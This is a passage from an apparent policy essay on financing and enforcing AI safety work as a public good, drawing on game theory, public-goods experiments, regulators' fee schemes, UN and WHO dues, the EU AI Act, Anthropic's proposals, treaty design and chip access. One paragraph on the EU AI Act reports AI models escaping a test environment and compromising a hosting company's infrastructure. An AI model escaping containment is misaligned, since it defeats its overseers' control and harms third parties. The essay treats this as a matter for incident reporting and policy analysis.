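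The least careful developer may not be the most dangerous one. For example, in Fudenberg and Koh's racing model, only the leading firm's progress creates the risk, so slowing the firm behind it makes no difference. A body that looked only for the developers with the worst security could spend its money on small ones whose models are not worth stealing. It should look for the least careful developers among those with the most capable models.

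If the danger comes from how fast the leaders move, money may not help much. Grace classes both a race to superintelligence and attempts by one country to seize its benefits as problems of mutual restraint, another category from Barrett's book. In Barrett's scheme, these problems call for agreement and enforcement, but not cost sharing.

Containment also has limited use once comparable models are public. Casper and colleagues report estimates that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. The safeguards on open-weight models are relatively easy to remove. Better security at the leading developers may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only a few months, unless developers of open models also withhold that capability.

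### Producing a method and adopting it

A breakthrough protects people only when developers use it. Suppose the numbers 10, 6 and 2 now measure the quality of three developers' safety methods. If the first developer publishes its method and the others adopt it, all three reach 10. If the third keeps its old method, and one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, protection stays at 2. Another 6 units of research could raise the best method to 16 and still leave protection at 2. Research can therefore start as a best-effort problem and become a weakest-effort one, as it did with polio.

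This applies only to harms where one failure is enough. With everyday harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, each developer that adopts a better method protects its own users. The benefits add up, so partial adoption is well worth having.

Some evidence suggests that adoption is already a bottleneck. Casper and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. For child safety and image-based abuse, they describe the science as comparatively mature and the main constraints as standardisation, adoption and making safeguards hard to remove. But they list other problems that need new methods, including tests that models cannot recognise as tests, so this evidence does not justify moving all the money out of research.

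Developers are most likely to adopt a published safety method without further pressure or funding when it also improves their product, as constitutional AI did for DeepSeek. They don't get that benefit from a safeguard that makes a model slower or more expensive to run. A central body that funds research on such safeguards should expect to spend money and use its authority to get them adopted too.

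Some developers may lack the staff or computing power to adopt a method, and a central body can help them directly. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) shows that when the weakest effort determines the outcome for everyone, lowering even one contributor's costs benefits everyone. Funding ready-made security tools for a struggling developer could therefore be worthwhile for its competitors.

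When a rich developer ignores a known safeguard, the body needs a minimum standard and some way to enforce it, such as the law. The developer does not need a subsidy, and paying whoever does least would encourage others to do less. Varian finds that strict liability, which makes a party pay for failures however careful it was, does not generally produce the right effort under the weakest-effort rule. A standard of due care can do so, because only those who fall below it pay for the losses that a failure causes to others. With a standard, each developer also knows what to expect of the rest, which matters when nobody wants to do more than the least careful.

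Inspectors have to be able to check compliance with the standard. In the 1920s, governments began negotiating limits on the oil that tankers flushed into the sea, but they had no effective way to enforce them. In the 1970s a new treaty, MARPOL, instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. This was easy to check, and Barrett's chapter reports perfect compliance. A rule that developers must use a particular safeguard would likewise be easier to enforce than a rule that their models must be safe, but the body would have to update it far more often than a rule about tankers.

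## Compulsory contributions and penalties

A developer saves money if it ignores a known safeguard, or uses everyone else's findings while publishing none of its own. A body with legal authority can remove that saving by ordering developers or states to contribute and penalising those that don't. It can also set a levy high enough to outweigh the voluntary contributions it crowds out, which a small levy does not.

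### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose that contributing one unit to a shared resource costs a developer 1 and brings it 0.3 in benefits. Withholding the unit then saves it 0.7. If the body detects withholding with probability p and charges a penalty F each time, a developer that weighs only expected costs will contribute when

p × F > s

where s is the saving. With s = 0.7 and detection one time in five, the penalty must exceed 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, which is five times the saving. If the body caught every second case, anything above 1.4 would do.

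The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that a heavy fine can replace costly detection. But no fine can take more than a company owns, and courts rarely ruin a company over a small breach. Wrongful penalties also weaken the incentive to contribute. If the body penalises honest contributors with probability q, contributing no longer avoids the penalty entirely, and the condition becomes (p − q) × F > s. If q is one in ten, the required penalty in the example doubles to 7.

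In the four-developer example, a levy of $25 million on each developer brought the research pool to its efficient size of $100 million. If only one developer refuses to pay, it keeps its $25 million, but the pool shrinks to $75 million and that developer loses some research that it values. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| | Value of the lost research | Gain from refusing | Penalty needed if detection is certain | Penalty needed if detection is one in five |
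|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.5 | 13.5 | over 13.5 | over 67 |
| B | 8.6 | 16.4 | over 16.4 | over 82 |
| C | 5.8 | 19.2 | over 19.2 | over 96 |
| D | 2.9 | 22.1 | over 22.1 | over 111 |

D values the research least, so it has the most to gain by refusing to contribute. A central body always notices an unpaid bill, and a penalty of $23 million would make all four developers pay. Evasion is much harder to detect if developers may instead share $25 million worth of research, because a developer could relabel product work as safety work or hand over its least useful results. If the body caught this only one time in five, it would need a penalty of more than $100 million to deter D. A body with few inspectors should therefore prefer to collect money.

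### Experiments on punishment

Enforcement is itself a kind of public good, since everyone gains when free-riders start to contribute, including those who did nothing to enforce it. *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (Yamagishi, 1986) tested whether people would fund enforcement anyway. Players in groups of four chose how much money to give to the group, and the experimenter doubled each gift and divided it among the other three. Players could also pay into a second fund, which was used to fine whoever had given the least to the group. The fine equalled the amount in the fund in one version and three times that amount in another.

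Players did pay for punishment, and the stronger punishment system raised cooperation. Players who had scored low on a measure of trust contributed little without the system but were especially willing to fund it. AI developers who distrust one another might likewise want an enforcer, as long as each expects it to act against the others too.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) let players punish one another directly. Players in groups of four each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so keeping one gained its owner 0.6 tokens and cost the group 0.6 overall. After seeing what the others had given, players could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Contributions fell over ten rounds without punishment, but with it, groups whose members stayed the same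 ended up giving about 90% of their tokens.

The costs of peer punishment often exceed its benefits to the group, though, as Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) note in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*. In their own experiment, players tacitly left punishment to the strongest member, even when that member lost money by punishing. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) found in *Building the Leviathan* that peer punishment failed to overcome free-riding in the groups they studied, but cooperation lasted when members could transfer their power to punish to someone else. Cooperators who did not want to punish gave their power to people who did.

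People also come to prefer a group with penalties once they have seen the alternative. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had 84 players choose in each of 30 rounds between a community where members could punish and reward one another and one where they couldn't. About a third chose the first community at the start. By the end, more than 90% chose it and contributed almost everything they had, while contributions in the other community had collapsed.

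This is encouraging for a central body, but the design leaves out an important feature of AI safety: a developer that moves to a country without a levy can still read the published research that the levy pays for. Each community had its own common fund, so anyone who left to escape the penalties also lost the benefits.

How an enforcer is chosen also affects contributions. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) ran a public goods game with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer groups. Farmers contributed more when a single monitor could penalise the others, and they contributed the most when they had elected the monitor. Monitors picked by lottery had the same powers but raised contributions less. A body whose members choose its leadership may therefore need less coercion than one that a single powerful state imposes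 on the rest.

Central punishment does not always raise contributions. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, compared it with peer punishment when players had imperfect information about what others gave. At intermediate levels of error, peer punishment escalated and often fell on people who had cooperated. A central punisher largely avoided this, but cooperation was no higher. A central body that can't tell who is contributing may therefore be fairer than competitors accusing one another, but it may not get more research done.

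Punishment may sometimes be unnecessary. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, found that a simple message appealing to players' goodwill could sustain high cooperation over many rounds without penalties. Olson and Zeckhauser expected little from moral appeals, but they were writing about alliances whose small members gain little from giving more. An appeal may work better among equals who can all see that they would gain.

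These experiments involve small stakes and an experimenter who collects every fine. They give good reason to think that credible penalties raise contributions and that people care who imposes them. They can't show how large a fine an AI company would need to face, or whether a government would be willing to impose it. Unlike companies, players cannot hire lawyers, lobby to cut the enforcer's budget or train a model in secret. Companies probably follow the deterrence condition more closely than students do, because they employ people to calculate such costs. States can also stop paying and leave, which almost no player could do.

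### Regulators funded by industry fees

Within one country, the easiest levy to enforce is a fee attached to a licence or an application. A company that does not pay cannot do business, so non-payment is almost certain to be detected and the penalty is severe.

A 2019 law requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, to recover roughly its whole budget from the companies it regulates, apart from certain excluded activities. The commission charges by the hour for work on a particular company's application or inspection. It collects the remaining costs through annual fees, which come to about $5 million for each operating reactor.

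The hourly charge pays for a service to one company. The annual fee covers general work, including research that informs the rules for every reactor, and no operator can benefit from that work while leaving its competitors to pay for it. By law, taxpayers fund some work, such as preparing rules for advanced reactors, whose future operators may not exist yet. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty charging for research on models that nobody has built.

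Drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since 1992. An application that includes clinical data now costs more than $4 million, and fees cover around two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. To keep the fees from crowding out public money, Congress lets the FDA collect them only if it keeps spending an inflation-adjusted minimum of taxpayers' money on drug review.

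The FDA agreed to review deadlines in exchange for the fees, and it renegotiates the terms with the companies every five years. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data. Fees can pay for a large regulator, but the companies paying them may demand faster decisions in return. For a body meant to slow the release of dangerous models when necessary, a fixed annual charge is safer than a fee that companies renegotiate.

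### Assessed contributions from states

The United Nations General Assembly divides the regular budget among members by a formula based mainly on national income, and caps each member's share at 22%, which only the United States reaches. An international organisation has no licence to withhold from members that don't pay, but under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member whose arrears equal two full years of contributions loses its vote in the Assembly.

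Non-payment is always detected because the UN publishes who has paid, but the penalty is too weak. A member can fall almost two years behind without penalty, and a permanent member of the Security Council that lost its General Assembly vote would still have its veto.

UN members ended 2025 owing a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget, and in January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned them of "imminent financial collapse". By early February, the United States owed about $2.2 billion, including its bill for 2026. UN officials said this was more than 95% of all unpaid contributions. Larger economies were the better payers in Olson and Zeckhauser's figures from the 1960s, but the US arrears show that size doesn't guarantee payment.

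The threat of losing voting rights has had some effect. In 1999, when the United States was close to losing its vote in the UN General Assembly, Congress agreed to release $926 million in arrears. But the United States, the largest contributor, used its debt to negotiate a discount. Congress attached conditions to the payment, and the Assembly then lowered the ceiling on any member's share of the budget from 25% to 22%.

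As the compulsory share of its budget shrank, the World Health Organization (WHO) came to depend on voluntary funding, much of which donors earmarked for their own purposes. By 2020, compulsory contributions, known as assessed contributions, supplied less than a fifth of its income, and the rest was mostly voluntary. In 2022, members agreed to raise the assessed share in steps, aiming to cover half of the core budget by 2030–31.

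The United States, the largest donor to the World Health Organization (WHO), gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave, and left a year later owing about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. Congress had promised in 1948 that the country would pay its dues before any withdrawal, but the WHO has no practical way to collect them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities and funds this work through its regular budget. Members must contribute to that budget, and the same two-year rule on voting applies. A voluntary fund, with a suggested share for each member, pays for much of the agency's technical help to poorer countries. Compulsory funding protects inspections, which benefit all members, from donors' changing preferences, but only while members stay in the agency. North Korea left in 1994 during a dispute over inspections.

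An AI body with assessed contributions would depend heavily on the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers and already receive the largest UN bills. A formula could divide the costs among members, but it could not stop either country from leaving. To discourage them from leaving, the body would have to withhold something they want if they left, such as test results or access to a market.

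### The EU AI Act

The European Union has far more power over AI companies than the UN has over states. A developer can avoid EU law only by giving up a market of about 450 million people. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

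Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and require access to a model, which it can evaluate itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

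A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a fine of at most €600 million. If the Commission detects a particular breach one time in five, the expected fine is at most €120 million, so a company that saves more than this by cutting a safety programme would still gain financially. Losing the European market would cost it much more, so recalls and restrictions are probably the stronger deterrent, if companies believe that the Commission would use them.

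Reporting duties improve detection and can also produce information that other developers can use. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told both the public and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A public account lets every developer check its own test environment for the same weakness, while a confidential report informs only the regulator, and the Act obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets.

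The Act mostly makes each company police itself under supervision. It does not require developers to fund a common research programme, publish the safety methods they invent, or pay for their own supervision, and fines normally go into the EU's general budget. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the largest online platforms pay the Commission an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income to cover the cost of supervising them. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 an EU court found that the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set the calculation method, but it did not strike down the principle that platforms should pay. A similar fee on AI developers would be easy to collect and could fund shared tests.

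### Amodei's plan and the Anthropic bill

One of the most detailed proposals in the United States comes from a developer, Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long relied on what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that other companies can adopt safety methods once Anthropic publishes them, and that competition for staff pushes them to match its practices. But he no longer thinks this is enough. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his warning that a single company that departs from common practice could endanger everyone, even if most others are careful. This is the weakest-effort problem, and it calls for a minimum standard more than a common fund.

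The November 2026 plan has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block both their release and their internal use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
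- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- The law would moderate the speed at which the whole industry advances.

The first three parts make companies examine their own models or let others do so. The last two require restraint. None is a levy or requires companies to share the safety methods they develop. Incident disclosures would be a public good, and so would the tests if one agency developed them for every company and published them. Licensed private testers could instead do separate work for each client and keep their methods secret.

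The plan does address a disadvantage that careful companies now bear alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" when US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A mandatory waiting period would impose a similar delay on competitors. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland supports the first three parts of the plan but argues that making the risk very small would take years of slowdown, more than the US lead over China allows. A national body could not bring about such a long slowdown by itself.

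Amodei also wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability is necessary but insufficient. Varian found that this kind of standard could produce the right effort under the weakest-effort rule. It gives a company a reason to adopt a known safeguard, but not to pay for research into a better one for everybody.

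The draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, is narrower than the plan. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would check the models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

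This arrangement makes developers pay for evaluation, but each buys its own. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises it for letting evaluators certify themselves and for never allowing the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. An evaluator that spent money on developing better tests would then have to charge more and could lose clients, so the supply of good tests might fall even as the number of evaluations rose.

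A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that a central body could prevent much of this. Factories there had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change this for a random group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became much less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories cut their pollution. Judging whether a model is dangerous is harder than measuring pollution, so repeat measurements would be less decisive in AI, but random assignment and central payment would still remove the incentive to please the client.

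Anthropic's own policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, preceded the bill and comes closer to supporting a shared resource. It asks governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and ensure that they have funding, without specifying who should pay how much. It also proposes penalties tied to global revenue that rise with repeated violations. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. A levy with the same thresholds would exempt small developers but let them free-ride.

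Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that a June 2026 House discussion draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre, $300 million over three years. Companies that broke the rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting 100 days could cost $100 million. If only one such violation in five were detected, the expected penalty would be at most $20 million, which would deter only companies that stood to save less than that.

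Taxpayers would pay the $300 million for a resource that all developers could use. Congress could charge the developers instead, as it does with nuclear operators. That would be fairer to taxpayers, but the centre would do more testing only if Congress kept up its own funding. The FDA's minimum-spending rule is designed to ensure this for the FDA.

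## Exclusion and conditional membership

Congress can make US developers pay for a testing centre, but no international body can make the United States or China pay for one. Either country can refuse to join or leave later, so the body has to make membership worth more than it costs, usually by withholding something valuable from non-members.

### Why a treaty stops at three members

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that no third party can enforce. A state joins such a treaty only if it benefits from joining, and stays only if leaving would make it worse off.

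A simple version has ten identical states. Each can make one contribution to shared safety work, which takes 1 unit from that state and gives 0.4 units to every state, including itself. No state contributes on its own, because it would lose 1 unit to gain 0.4. States that join a treaty choose together whatever is best for them as a group.

Two members would still contribute nothing, because a contribution of 1 is worth only 0.8 to the pair. With three members it is worth 1.2, so each contributes 1 and receives 1.2, a net gain of 0.2. A member that left would lose this gain, because the other two would stop contributing, so all three stay. A fourth member would contribute 1 and receive 1.6, a net gain of 0.6. Outsiders already receive 1.2 without contributing, so none of them joins.

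The treaty produces a total gain of 9, compared with 30 if all ten states contributed. The seven outsiders receive 8.4 of the 9, and the three members, who make all the contributions, share the remaining 0.6. The shortfall grows with the number of states. With 100 states, the treaty would still have only three members and would achieve 3% of the possible gain instead of 30%.

Barrett uses two richer models. In one, the size of the treaty, its terms and the behaviour of outsiders depend on one another. In the other, countries play the same game repeatedly and can renegotiate. In both, a treaty improves little on no cooperation when many countries share the resource.

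### Exclusion and tipping points

Now suppose the body can stop outsiders from receiving a share e of the benefit. When the treaty has k members, an outsider gets 0.4k(1 − e). If it joins, it gets 0.4(k + 1) − 1. Joining is better when

k > 1.5/e

The table compares the two choices for a state that is still outside.

| Members so far | Payoff from joining | Staying out, no exclusion | Staying out, e = 0.25 | Staying out, e = 0.5 |
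|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

If outsiders lose half the benefit, a fourth state neither gains nor loses by joining the first three. A fifth state gains by joining the first four, and so does every state after it. If outsiders lose a quarter of the benefit, a state gains by joining only if there are already at least seven members.

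This creates a tipping point. With e at 0.25, a treaty with five members shrinks back to three because each member would do better by leaving, while one with eight grows until all ten states have joined. Exclusion can sustain full membership only if e exceeds 1.5/9, or about 17%, because the tenth state faces nine members.

A threat of exclusion reduces the total gain only if some parties stay outside. If a treaty with e at 0.25 stalls at three members, each of the seven outsiders loses 0.3 and nobody benefits from excluding them, so the total gain falls from 9 to 6.9.

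### Minimum-participation clauses

A treaty can get past a tipping point with a minimum-participation clause, a rule that the agreement binds nobody until enough parties have joined. In the example with e at 0.25, the clause would set the threshold at seven. A state then risks nothing by ratifying early, since the treaty doesn't bind it until six others have ratified too. The seventh state gets 1.8 if it ratifies and nothing if it refuses, because the treaty doesn't take effect without it. After that, the remaining three gain by joining.

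A clause requiring all ten states to ratify the treaty would not fully replace exclusion. If the clause held, each state would get 3 by ratifying and nothing by refusing. But if nine had ratified and the tenth refused, the nine would still gain 2.6 each by going ahead without it, and the tenth would get 3.6 as a free-rider. The tenth state can therefore expect the others to drop the requirement.

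High thresholds also give individual states a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and some still have not. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by states responsible for 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions. Once the United States refused to ratify, Russia's ratification became essential. Russia ratified only after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

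Kyoto also did little to keep members in. Canada announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, and paid no penalty for missing its target. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, and that without such enforcement, tightening Kyoto's limits would achieve little.

The drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide whether it needs ratification by the United States and China to enter into force. Requiring both would let either country block the treaty or demand concessions, but if neither were required, it could take effect without the states that host most of the leading developers.

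### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. It combined a participation threshold with exclusion and payments. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. The threshold included consumption because a hundred small consumers could not have protected the ozone layer. An AI treaty could similarly base its threshold on shares of the world's computing power or chip production.

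Members agreed to stop trading the chemicals with non-members, and later to stop importing products that contained them. A country that stayed out would lose a source of chemicals and a market for its refrigerators. The restrictions also limited leakage, in which a risky activity moves outside a body's authority, because a factory that moved to a non-member country could no longer sell to members. A non-member could be exempted if it showed that it was meeting the treaty's limits, which gave outsiders a reason to change their behaviour even if they didn't want to sign.

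Trade restrictions were not enough to persuade poorer countries to join, since they had contributed little to the problem and expected to need cheap refrigeration. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members also agreed to create a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the additional costs of compliance. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations has now joined.

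The ten-state example shows why a fund can succeed where exclusion fails. Even if outsiders received nothing, a state that values each contribution at only 0.1 would not gain by joining the other nine, because it would pay 1 and receive benefits worth 1. But its contribution is worth 3.6 to the other nine, so they can cover its whole cost and still gain 2.6.

Ozone was probably an easier problem than AI safety, though. The US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that cutting the chemicals would be worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. Even so, Barrett (1999) groups ozone with climate change and migratory tuna fishing as problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off when each player pursues its own interest. Since nearly everyone joined, members rarely had to carry out their threat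 to restrict trade. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the trade restrictions from that of the fund or the falling cost of substitutes.

### Climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus tested the effect of trade penalties in a 2015 paper, *Climate Clubs*. In his model, club members agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Each of 15 regions joins only if it gains. He ran the simulation with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10%.

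Without a tariff, no region joined at any of these carbon prices. At $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly all of them. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff left some regions out. A given tariff harms an outsider equally at any carbon price, but the cost of joining rises with the price. A body that can threaten outsiders with only a modest loss should therefore limit how much it asks members to contribute.

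The simulations show what would be in each region's interest, but governments do not always act on that interest. A uniform tariff would conflict with existing trade law, as Nordhaus acknowledged, and an excluded region could retaliate with tariffs of its own. Barrett warned in a 2008 paper that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommended splitting the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. AI safety could also be divided among separate but linked agreements, so that a dispute over chip exports would not also end cooperation on testing.

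### Chip access as an incentive

Chips may be the most practical thing for an AI body to withhold. Developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, has proposed using access to chips to get states to sign safety commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), an international agency would monitor computing, and only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of it. Restrictions on chip imports would enforce this. Belfield also proposes a joint laboratory that would train frontier models and share them under the agency's supervision.

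Chips also avoid the tipping point. Suppose all the safety benefits go to everyone, but members also get access to chips, worth v to each of them. A state gains by joining when

0.4(k + 1) − 1 + v > 0.4k

which simplifies to v > 0.6, however many members there are. If access is worth that much, even the first state gains by joining. The body would need no minimum-participation clause and would not have to keep any safety findings secret. Doubling the size of each contribution would double the required value of access to 1.2.

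Exclusion is difficult because exporters have to be willing to lose sales. In January 2026 the United States changed its rules to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which administers US export controls, required Chinese buyers to screen their own customers and required an independent US laboratory to test the chips. Governments can evidently attach conditions to chip sales, but these conditions concern the chips and who uses them, so they give Chinese developers no reason to test their models more carefully or pay for safety research.

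Chip access also works least well as an incentive for the states that matter most. The United States has little to gain from an offer of chips that its own companies design, and restrictions encourage China to make its own. *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势* (Zhang, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, cites Associated Press reporting that US export controls have helped China's chipmakers and weakened Nvidia's position there. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound, because a buyer that expects to lose its supplier will look for another. The incentive should work better on countries that want large data centres and can't make advanced chips themselves.

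### Conditional treaties

The two most detailed treaty proposals of 2025 both need the United States and China to take part, but they use conditions differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes access depend on membership. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Inspectors would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

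This treaty mainly requires restraint from its members. Members of an executive council, initially the United States and China, would fund the regular budget through assessed contributions. Ordinary members would not pay toward it, which makes joining cheap for small states. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by these two powers to bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, by imposing economic sanctions.

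Scher and colleagues want nearly universal membership because a single outsider could undo the agreement. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for somebody else to catch up. Their closest precedent, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Three or four exceptions may be tolerable under a nuclear weapons treaty, but by their reasoning even one would be too many under a treaty on superintelligence.

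Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty, but the condition concerns test results and gives states no reason to join. Developers could train models above a computing threshold only under supervision, with audits during training by AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to pause the work.

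Drawing on other proposals, Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and the sharing of AI's benefits the most promising incentives. They describe a scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues in which an international organisation would certify countries that meet its standards. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Each new member would therefore increase what outsiders lose, much as in Nordhaus's club. Until enough large markets had joined, a country might lose more trade through certification than it protected.

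None of these incentives automatically funds shared research or tests. A country can keep its developers below a computing threshold, pass every inspection and still leave the research to others. To reduce free-riding on shared safety resources, a treaty would also have to make contributing to them a condition of membership.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Governments have already begun to form clubs around AI technology, although not mainly for safety. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United Kingdom, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration's purpose as combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

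The San Francisco Declaration belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. Its signatories agreed on what to protect, from software and manufacturing knowledge to ports and power networks. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The security and resilience group might cover model theft, which would help with containment. But published accounts of the declaration mention no common fund for safety research, no shared tests and no computing power for safety researchers.

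Funding linked to Pax Silica also has other purposes. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department intends to put $250 million into a fund for critical minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, but found no confirmation that any of it had been spent. The department has also proposed spending up to $50 million on a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. A body rationing chips would need a similar system to detect smuggling, so this one could become useful for safety, although that is not its stated aim.

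The declaration also doesn't exclude anyone by itself. It creates no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Members get some practical benefits from Pax Silica, such as the pilot service that Edwards (2026) reported in *State Department Launches AI Export ‘Concierge’ Pilot for Pax Silica Partners*, but they don't earn these benefits through safety work. If anything, the initiative leans away from safety requirements. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes a separate statement from June in which nearly three dozen countries committed to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation.

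Pax Silica's membership makes it a plausible starting point for conditional chip access. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. These members are home to the main designers and manufacturers of advanced AI chips, and to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Together they could restrict supply far more effectively than the United States could alone. Bean also notes criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

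China is not a member of Pax Silica. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an English commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group "an exclusive small circle". A safety club could answer this complaint by publishing conditions that any country, including China, could meet. Pax Silica has no such safety conditions, so excluding China puts no pressure on it to contribute to safety.

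### Withholding safety from outsiders

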